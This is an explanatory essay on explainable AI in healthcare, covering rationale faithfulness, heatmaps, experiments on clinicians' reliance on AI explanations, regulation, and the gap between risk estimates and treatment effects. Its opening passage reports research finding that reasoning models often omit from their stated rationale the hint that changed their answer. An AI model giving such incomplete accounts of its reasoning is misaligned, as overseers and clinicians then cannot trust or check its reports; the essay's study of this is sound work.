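Researchers can test a language model's rationale by asking a question with and without a hint at a particular answer. In the cases where the hint changed the answer, they check whether the rationale mentions the hint. For example, a model might diagnose a heart attack from a patient's notes, but switch to acid reflux when researchers add a note that a senior colleague suspects reflux. If the new rationale discusses only the patient's diet, it omits the hint that changed the answer.

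Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the questions came from general and scientific exams, so the percentages may not apply to a current model reading medical records.

Those models wrote out their steps before answering, a process called chain-of-thought. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that users often see only a summary of this text, sometimes written by a smaller model, so the summary can be wrong even if the original is faithful. They accept that chain-of-thought can make answers more accurate, but want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. Their argument is conceptual, and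 the recommendation seems too broad. A rationale that mentions a high potassium level can prompt a doctor to recheck the blood test, which is useful even if the potassium didn't affect the model's answer. To find out whether it did, a clinic can change the potassium level in the record and see whether the model's estimate changes.

### Can an explanation justify a single decision?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, argues that present methods can't reliably explain a model's individual decisions. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. A highlighted patch of lung may contain a shadow from pneumonia as well as a rib, a blood vessel and part of a tube. A doctor who suspects pneumonia will naturally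 assume that the model responded to the shadow.

The explanation can also be wrong, and the doctor has no way to check it for the patient in question, so a doctor who was unsure whether to trust the model's output may now doubt the explanation too. Ghassemi and her co-authors therefore want hospitals to rely on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other places, and they oppose requiring explanations before a model can be used. Doctors already accept this kind of evidence for drugs. They prescribe paracetamol because it works in trials, although researchers still disagree about exactly how it works.

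Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* describes Babic and colleagues' argument that explanations produced after the fact give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

The main reply is that the same methods find faults during development and audits. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to the trade magazine CLP, the networks did well on unused images from the original dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on a second dataset meant to represent new hospitals. The researchers then used heatmaps and computer-altered images to find out why. Wienholt and colleagues report that some of the networks relied on side markers and bright areas at the edges of the images.

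This case supports both sides, because validation revealed a problem and the explanations helped to identify it. But validation at another hospital can miss a shortcut that exists there too. Chest drains are common wherever doctors treat collapsed lungs, so a model that relies on the drain could do well in every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. In one of Wienholt and colleagues' X-rays, the models wrongly predicted a collapsed lung, and all four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, highlighted a chest drain.

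Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations are useful for finding faults, so the disagreement is mostly about doctors using them at the bedside. A developer can look at hundreds of heatmaps, notice that many highlight a tube, digitally remove the tube and run the model again. If a third of the heatmaps are misleading, the developer loses some time. A doctor has only the patient's heatmap and usually can't tell whether it is misleading.

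## What people do with an explained risk: the experiments

A doctor who sees a misleading heatmap might follow it, ignore it or examine the patient again. Researchers test this by giving people cases with known answers and scoring their decisions. Whether explanations seem to help depends heavily on what the researchers compare.

### Testing the explanation separately from the estimate

In a fair test, people decide some cases without help, some with a risk estimate, and some with both an estimate and an explanation. If nobody sees the estimate by itself, an improvement could come from either the estimate or the explanation.

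In an often-cited 2018 experiment, Scott Lundberg, one of the inventors of SHAP, and his colleagues replayed records of real operations to a small group of anaesthetists, who judged how likely each patient was to run short of oxygen in the next few minutes. The anaesthetists did better when a system showed them the risk and the factors behind it. The team calculated that if anaesthetists normally anticipate 15% of these events, they could anticipate 30% with the system. This early result was encouraging, but the anaesthetists never saw the risk without the factors, so the risk estimate alone may account for all of the improvement.

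Researchers also need to score cases where the model is right separately from cases where it is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Everyone saw a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction and the model's confidence, while others saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or written reasons from GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help, and the researchers chose them so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points.

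| Help | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons had the best average because the model was usually right. If it had been right about only half of the photographs and people had reacted in the same way, written reasons would have lowered their accuracy by almost 4 points, and the bare prediction would have lowered it by 3. A vendor could therefore make an explanation look better or worse by choosing how many of the model's mistakes to include in the test.

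Most of the improvement in the average came from people no longer mistaking harmless moles for melanomas. This prevents needless worry but finds few extra cancers.

### Trust, confidence and preference

Many studies measure whether people trust or like an explanation, which is easier than measuring whether it improves their decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that when a system explained its output, dermatologists trusted it more and were more confident in their own diagnoses, which is good only if the extra confidence is justified.

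In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics a system that charts how a patient's risk has changed and lists the factors behind it. The clinicians became more confident and found the work less demanding, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as before. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians with a decision aid for autism diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. Their confidence did not vary with the aid's accuracy, so it could not help them detect bad suggestions.

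Preferences are even less direct evidence of how people make decisions. Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap*, showed 14 healthcare professionals in Bangladesh three cases of risk in pregnancy, each with three kinds of output. Of the 42 responses, 30 favoured written rules combined with SHAP attributions, 10 SHAP alone and 2 the bare score. Both responses favouring the bare score were for the low-risk patient, whose case had the least to explain.

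These clinicians, all with less than five years' experience, clearly wanted reasons, but the survey didn't test whether the reasons improved their decisions. The explanations were popular even though they relied on partly artificial data. The input with the most influence on the model was a score for access to healthcare, which the researchers had generated from regional data and added to an existing set of patient records.

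People can also like explanations without changing their decisions. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a system that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and suggests changes to the rota. The 16 participants, mostly ward managers, generally spoke well of the explanations. On average, they accepted 4.44 of six suggestions without reasons and 4.50 with them, and their confidence hardly changed. The reasons were very short, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and a manager could probably have guessed most of them. The researchers didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so the result can't show whether participants accepted the good ones.

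The same managers had trouble reading the uncertainty in the forecasts. The software drew a pale band around each forecast, wider when the forecast was less certain, and a button opened an explanation of the band. When asked which days had the most certain forecasts of nursing demand, the managers scored only 0.38 on a scale where 1 means finding exactly the right days. They scored 0.94 when asked which days needed action. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7 when the bands appeared. Lower confidence would be reasonable if they had understood the uncertainty, but most had misread it.

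Giving people a false explanation can show whether they use its content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test of an insulin dosing system. In ten cases, the developers shuffled the factors and their contributions without telling the clinicians. If clinicians became just as confident with the shuffled reasons, the presence of an explanation would be reassuring them, whatever it contained. Lack and colleagues cite research suggesting that even random explanations can increase trust. More experiments should include such a comparison, much as drug trials include a placebo.

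### Heatmaps and a biased model

Explanations are supposed to let doctors notice when a model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

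The clinicians first worked on two cases without a model's help, and their accuracy was 73.0% (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). They then saw estimates for six more patients, three from a normal model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps as well, while the other 231 saw only the estimates.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
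|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Normal model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the normal model, the heatmap group gained 1.5 points more than the other group. The two intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence of a benefit.

Clinicians did much worse with the biased model than on their own, and the heatmaps reduced the loss by only 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have prevented more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse, so the experiment gives no good reason to rely on them as a safeguard.

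The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example of the planted bias. One model estimated a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To detect the fault from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, realise that low bone density suggests old age, and conclude that the model was responding to age instead of to the lungs. A sentence saying "this estimate is high mainly because of the patient's age" might have worked better, though the experiment didn't test one.

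The clinicians were answering a survey, and in a real hospital they might notice a model's bias over several months. But they also had no other patients waiting, which may have made the bias easier to notice than it would be at work. The experiment tested only heatmaps, whose faithfulness is doubtful, so it doesn't show whether other explanations would help.

### Written reasons

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care doctors, who had to name the skin condition in each photograph instead of choosing between two answers. Without the model's help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. With it, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. But unlike the untrained participants, the doctors improved most when they saw the prediction without an explanation. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*,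 the untrained participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The doctors also resisted bad advice better. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports that their accuracy held steady even when a wrong diagnosis came with a convincing rationale. Medical students given the same task deferred more to the advice. The researchers attribute the difference to clinical experience, which is plausible, but the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much. The result may not carry over to easier cases, where doctors are usually right on their own.

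*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result with specialists. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. Some worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

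Part of this gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The researchers repeated the comparison using only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists were then correct about 94% of the time with the steps and 90% with the diagnosis alone, and the steps had no statistically significant effect. However, discarding cases makes a real benefit harder to detect, and radiologists still did better with the steps in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes. The written reasons may well have helped, but they probably don't account for the whole gain.

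When GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists shown its list of five diagnoses gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was also wrong. With the steps or a single diagnosis, they did so in roughly 25% to 31%. This was unexpected because doctors make such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early.

### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

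Citing sources should make a model's answer easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. In their 2026 preprint, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

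To measure overreliance, the researchers looked only at cases where either the physician or CORA was initially right, but not both. When only CORA was right, the physician switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When only the physician was right, the physician kept that answer 64.6% of the time. Someone who always chose the right answer would score 100% on both measures.

These rates varied greatly with what the physicians thought of the sources:

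| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted CORA's correct answer | Resisted CORA's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Checking the sources made sense, because CORA was right more often when its sources supported its answer. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct diagnosis or treatment in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The experiment also had no group that saw the answers without sources, so it can't show what the sources added.

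By these counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. CORA made the physicians more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying all its answers.

### Better than a person, worse than the software

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) in Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

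The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes language models, using 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI beat people alone by a *g* of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. But in the much smaller set of results that included the AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by a *g* of 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

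People also gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation. This is the broadest evidence in favour of explanations, but it is weaker than it looks. The experiments being compared also differed in their tasks, participants and software, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The measure is also a problem, because if a model is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to follow it blindly will raise their average score, just as written reasons did for the untrained people judging moles.

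These averages don't mean that hospitals should remove the doctor whenever a model scores higher. In experiments, each task usually has one correct answer, and the person usually gets the same information as the software. A doctor on a ward can ask the patient another question, and also has to deal with cases unlike any in the experiment.

### When an explanation is likely to help

No single format works everywhere, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that designers have to match the kind of support to the task. Together, the experiments suggest five conditions that make an explanation more useful, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

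People can correct a model more easily when they have information it lacks, for instance that Anna had run up the stairs just before her blood pressure reading. In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when it outperformed them. This is moderately good evidence that people need something of their own to contribute, though it concerns AI help in general rather than explanations.

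In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed 25 physicians talking through difficult sepsis cases with displays that combined eight kinds of information, such as unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, and a recommended plan. One display estimated the patient's risk of needing a second drug and updated the estimate when the physician chose a different treatment. Some information helped physicians resolve contradictions, and some led them to consider alternatives or prefer a plan. They valued information most when it added to what they already knew and fitted the decision they were making. The study is useful evidence about how doctors think, but it can't show that their decisions improved, because nobody knows the best treatment for many of these patients.

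A user also has to be able to check the explanation against the case. The contrast between experienced doctors and medical students supports this, because both groups did the same task. Zhu and colleagues likewise saw senior clinicians search the patient's data to challenge the system, while junior ones used the system more as a guide to organising their analysis. But an explanation can also take the place of checking. Rollwagen and colleagues tracked the ward managers' eyes and found that when reasons accompanied the suggestions, the median share of time spent looking at the rota, where a manager could have spotted a bad suggestion, fell from 71% to 64%.

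*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust generally matched how good the AI was. In three of those 11, some clinicians still relied on it too much, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Hurried doctors may read the conclusion and skip the reasons because checking them takes time, but three studies are limited evidence. Researchers could easily test this by giving some participants a time limit.

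The evidence is stronger for having people make a judgement before they see the model's answer. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to decide before or after seeing the model's suggestion. When the model was wrong, both doctors and untrained people did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. Columbia DBMI adds that written explanations shown at the start made doctors especially deferential. A hospital could cheaply have its software hide the model's estimate until the doctor has entered their own. Deciding first doesn't fully protect against the model's errors, though. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered before seeing CORA's answer, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong.

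The explanation must also make the error obvious to the person looking at it. A list of contributions can expose a wrong blood pressure reading, but not a model that doubles everyone's risk. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes some people who had reached the wrong answer about radiology reports and switched to the right one after seeing the reasons for the AI's prediction, even though that prediction was also wrong. In Bangladesh, clinicians pointed out that the pregnancy model lacked the mother's obstetric history and how far along the pregnancy was. Jabbour's experiment is the main evidence that displaying an error may not be enough, because clinicians missed the fault even though the heatmaps showed it.

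### What regulators expect of the user

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, which rules out programs that draw heatmaps on X-rays.

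The US Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on 29 January 2026. The agency doubts that clinicians can independently review a tool's output when a decision is time-critical. A tool that warns of a patient's sudden deterioration is therefore likely to remain a regulated device, even if its warnings are well explained.

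The agency's doubt about urgent decisions is reasonable, although the experimental evidence on time pressure is limited. There is less support for the idea that being able to review the reasons will prevent overreliance. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment could see the sources and were told to judge each one, which is about as close to an independent review as an experiment can get. Most of them still changed a correct answer when CORA was wrong but a source seemed to support it.

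The condition also requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation. Developers don't have to show that clinicians catch mistakes when they do so. Software that meets all four conditions is exempt from the agency's rules for devices, under which a regulator might have asked for that evidence. Providing an explanation can therefore help a developer avoid the scrutiny that would show whether the explanation works.

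The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical ones. Once these rules apply, developers will have to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, which the Act mentions by name. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

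People who know about automation bias can still be swayed by it. To measure how well its staff resist it, a hospital could include a few cases with deliberately wrong estimates among the ordinary ones during training and count how often staff follow the wrong estimates.

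## From an explained risk to an intervention

Even a faithful explanation of a well-calibrated risk estimate can be a poor guide to treatment, because it lists the inputs that raised the estimate, and changing an input doesn't always change the risk.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient with an estimated 93% risk of returning to hospital within 30 days of going home, compared with an average of about 9%. The inputs that raised the estimate most were the patient's earlier visits, including 19 hospital stays in the past year. These stays are mostly a marker, which shows how ill the patient is but doesn't cause the illness. Turning the patient away next time would keep the count lower without making the patient healthier. Another patient, also at 93%, had recently received large doses of chemotherapy and related drugs. These drugs are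 a trace of care already given, and stopping them to lower the estimate could be fatal. Smoking, by contrast, is a cause of heart disease, so quitting lowers the risk. A list of how much each input contributed to the estimate doesn't show whether an input is a marker, a trace or a cause, because the model has learned only which inputs go with which outcomes.

The reasons can still suggest where to look for a remedy. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a student who may not finish high school because of one difficult course, bullying or a lack of transport, each of which calls for different help. They want people who know the field to connect the reason to a remedy, and the same applies to choosing help for a police officer a model has flagged.

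### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

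A less accurate program in the same project produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

If a hospital had used this pattern to decide whom to admit, it would have sent patients with asthma home with antibiotics because their estimated risk was low. They would not have received the treatment that made those estimates low.

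No hospital did this. Nobody could read the neural networks to check for the asthma rule, but the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they worried about faults they hadn't found. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which they could simply change the weight for asthma.

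Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, which has a readable curve for each input, on data from 14,199 patients from the project, 1,542 of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the estimated risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed. The team suspects that these patients also received earlier and more intensive care, but hasn't confirmed it. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 AUC on this dataset, so the additive model recovered most of that improvement.

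Experts can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) calls deletion a conservative edit, because it gives patients with asthma an average risk when their real risk without intensive care may be higher. Experts can't estimate the right value from the data, because so few of these patients went without that care. Caruana's lecture slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), warn developers to keep such inputs in the model. If they removed asthma before training, the model could learn the same pattern from wheezing, where it would be harder to spot.

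He also says the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which needs to know how likely patients are to die given the care they usually get.

### Three different quantities

A hospital deciding whom to treat needs other numbers. The table shows three invented pneumonia patients.

| Patient | Usual care | Risk of death with usual care | Risk of death without hospital care | Reduction from intensive care, compared with no hospital care |
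|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-year-old with asthma | Intensive care | 6% | 24% | 18 points |
| 85-year-old with advanced cancer | Ordinary ward | 40% | 44% | 6 points |
| Healthy 30-year-old | At home | 1% | 1% | 0 points |

A model trained on past patients estimates the risk of death with usual care. If the hospital admitted only people whose estimated risk was above 10%, it would send the patient with asthma home. Among 100 such patients, 24 would die instead of 6.

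Using the risk without hospital care would correct that mistake, because 24% is well above the threshold. But if the hospital gave its one free intensive care bed to the person at highest risk, it would choose the patient with cancer, whose risk would fall by 6 percentage points, over the patient with asthma, whose risk would fall by 18. Most of the older patient's risk comes from the cancer, which intensive care doesn't treat. A hospital might still put the sickest patient first because it considers that fairer, but it should know how many more people would die as a result.

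The person at highest risk sometimes does gain the most from an intervention. If a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes at every level of risk, as the earlier examples assumed, doctors can use the risk to decide who should get it. Finding out whether an intervention works this way requires trials, not just a risk model.

### Estimating who will benefit

Treatment-effect models estimate the gain directly. For people with characteristics *x*, such as a certain age and blood pressure, the average effect is

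*τ*(*x*) = E[ *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x* ]

where *Y*(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment, *Y*(0) is the same person's outcome without it, and E means the average. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. In a randomised experiment, however, chance decides who gets the treatment, so researchers can compare treated and untreated people who have similar characteristics.

A causal forest is a common way to estimate how a treatment would affect a particular person. It contains thousands of causal trees, each built from a different random sample. A causal tree is like an ordinary decision tree, except that it groups people by how the treatment affects them instead of by their outcomes. For a new person, the software gives most weight to the past participants who most often end up in the same group. It then subtracts the weighted average outcome of the untreated participants from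 that of the treated ones.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) applies this to an experiment with 25,167 students at three community colleges in New York. A random half received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The paper then estimates how much of this gain the colleges could have achieved by sending reminders to only half of the students.

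| Students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| The half with the largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% (95% interval 60% to 77%) |
| The half with the largest effects according to a simpler model | 75% (67% to 84%) |

Texting the students at highest risk of missing the deadline worked less well than texting students chosen at random. Many of the high-risk students were probably so far from applying that a text message made no difference, and students who had dropped out responded less than those still enrolled.

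The simpler model assumes that a reminder adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds of applying. If it adds 0.3, a 5% chance of applying rises to 6.6%, a 50% chance to 57.4%, and a 95% chance to 96.2%. Reminders should therefore go to students with a middling chance of applying. The simpler model did better than the causal forest because individual effects are hard to estimate, even with thousands of participants. The forest's estimates were also too extreme, with calibration slopes between 0.55 and 0.79 across two years of the experiment.

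*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a larger difference in medicine, from a reanalysis of a trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. Treating patients with a systolic pressure of 130 or more reduced their cardiovascular risk by an average of 1.65 percentage points, while treating those for whom a causal forest predicted a benefit reduced it by 9.36 points. Inoue helped to develop this approach, and the figures come from a single trial. Given how noisy the students' estimates were, doctors should wait for a new trial before withholding treatment from people with high blood pressure and a low predicted benefit.

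Researchers can also estimate effects from ordinary medical records, but only under assumptions that the pneumonia records probably violate. Treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics must be alike in everything else that affects the outcome (exchangeability). If doctors send patients to intensive care because they look sicker than their records suggest, intensive care will seem less effective than it is. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of receiving each treatment (positivity). If all patients with asthma go to intensive care, there are no asthma patients treated elsewhere to compare them with. The treatment must also be the same in the data and in practice (consistency). Results from a unit with one nurse per patient may not apply to a unit with one nurse for every four patients.

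Randomisation ensures exchangeability, but no ethics committee would let researchers send patients with asthma and pneumonia home at random. The risk these patients would face at home therefore has to be estimated from doctors' knowledge of asthma.

### How acting on a risk changes the data

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of a complication. Doctors treat all of them, the treatment works, and only 100 have the complication instead of 300. The model now appears to overestimate risk by a factor of three. If the hospital recalibrates it on these patients, similar patients will get an estimate of 10% next year. If doctors treat only patients whose estimated risk is at least 20%, these patients will go untreated, and 300 in every 1,000 will have the complication again. Treatment also made the data misleading in the asthma example, but here the model's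 estimates prompted that treatment.

A harmful model can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The centre treats only those a model predicts will live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the wrong patients.

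Some invented figures show why the centre might not notice. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months. When the fast-growing group no longer receives it, that group's survival falls to 25%. If the groups are the same size, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68, because more of the patients predicted to die early now do.

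Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed patients' outcomes and was useless for deciding on treatment. The proof covers a simplified setting in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, but it is still a good reason to doubt vendors who cite stable calibration as evidence that a model has improved care.

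To interpret a change in a model's accuracy, a hospital has to know which patients got treatment before and after it started using the model. A better check is to randomly choose which wards use the model, then compare how many patients die or have complications in each group.

### Recourse

People affected by a risk estimate can use the reasons given for it to dispute the decision or to try to get a better one next time. Disputing it requires only a faithful explanation. If a lender refuses a loan because of a missed payment that never happened, the applicant can have the record corrected whether or not missed payments cause people to default.

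Getting a better decision is harder, because the search for a counterfactual changes the model's inputs without accounting for what would happen in real life. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%, and an applicant has a risk of 12%. According to the explanation, her risk would have been 9% with €300 more income a month. She finds a better-paid job with a new employer and applies again. But the model also uses the number of years in the current job, and its drop from six to zero adds 4 percentage points. Her risk is now 13%, so the lender refuses her again. The explanation was correct about the model, but it didn't account for changing jobs affecting both inputs.

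Other advice changes the estimate without changing the risk. If savings lower the estimate, the applicant could borrow €5,000 from a friend for a week and get the loan, although she would be no better able to repay it. In medicine such advice can be absurd. A search on the unrepaired pneumonia model might show that a patient's estimated risk would be lower if he had asthma.

Advice meant to help someone change an outcome should therefore name an action the person can take, such as changing jobs, and account for how that action is likely to affect the model's other inputs. It should also be based on evidence that the action lowers the actual risk.

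### The legal right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are made by a computer alone. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

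In February 2025 the Court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on how much a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, even though, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen). The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

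The Court accepted that it may be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Giving them a complex formula is not enough. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must turn to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

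The ruling helps someone who suspects an error, but it doesn't oblige the company to show that following a counterfactual would make the customer more creditworthy. It also does little for a patient whose doctor considers a risk estimate before deciding, although the 2023 ruling might help if the doctor nearly always follows the software.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and some kinds of policing. If such a decision seriously harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and it excludes most medical software, which counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act.

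The date from which people can use Article 86 is open to argument. The Act originally set 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. For the uses that Article 86 covers, the new deadline is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it has probably applied since August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as those duties, and a company could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until those rules apply.

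The Omnibus also delayed the requirement for organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. Until the requirement applies, someone may have a right to an explanation of a decision without knowing that such a system was used.

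## Retinal photographs and cardiovascular risk

The retina, at the back of the eye, is one of the few places where doctors can see small blood vessels without surgery. Opticians and diabetes clinics photograph it routinely, and damage from high blood pressure often shows up there. Doctors might therefore use these photographs to estimate heart risk in people who have never had the blood test that most risk calculators need. This would help many people, since fewer than 30% of patients in one American registry had all the measurements for a ten-year estimate, mostly because their cholesterol values were missing.

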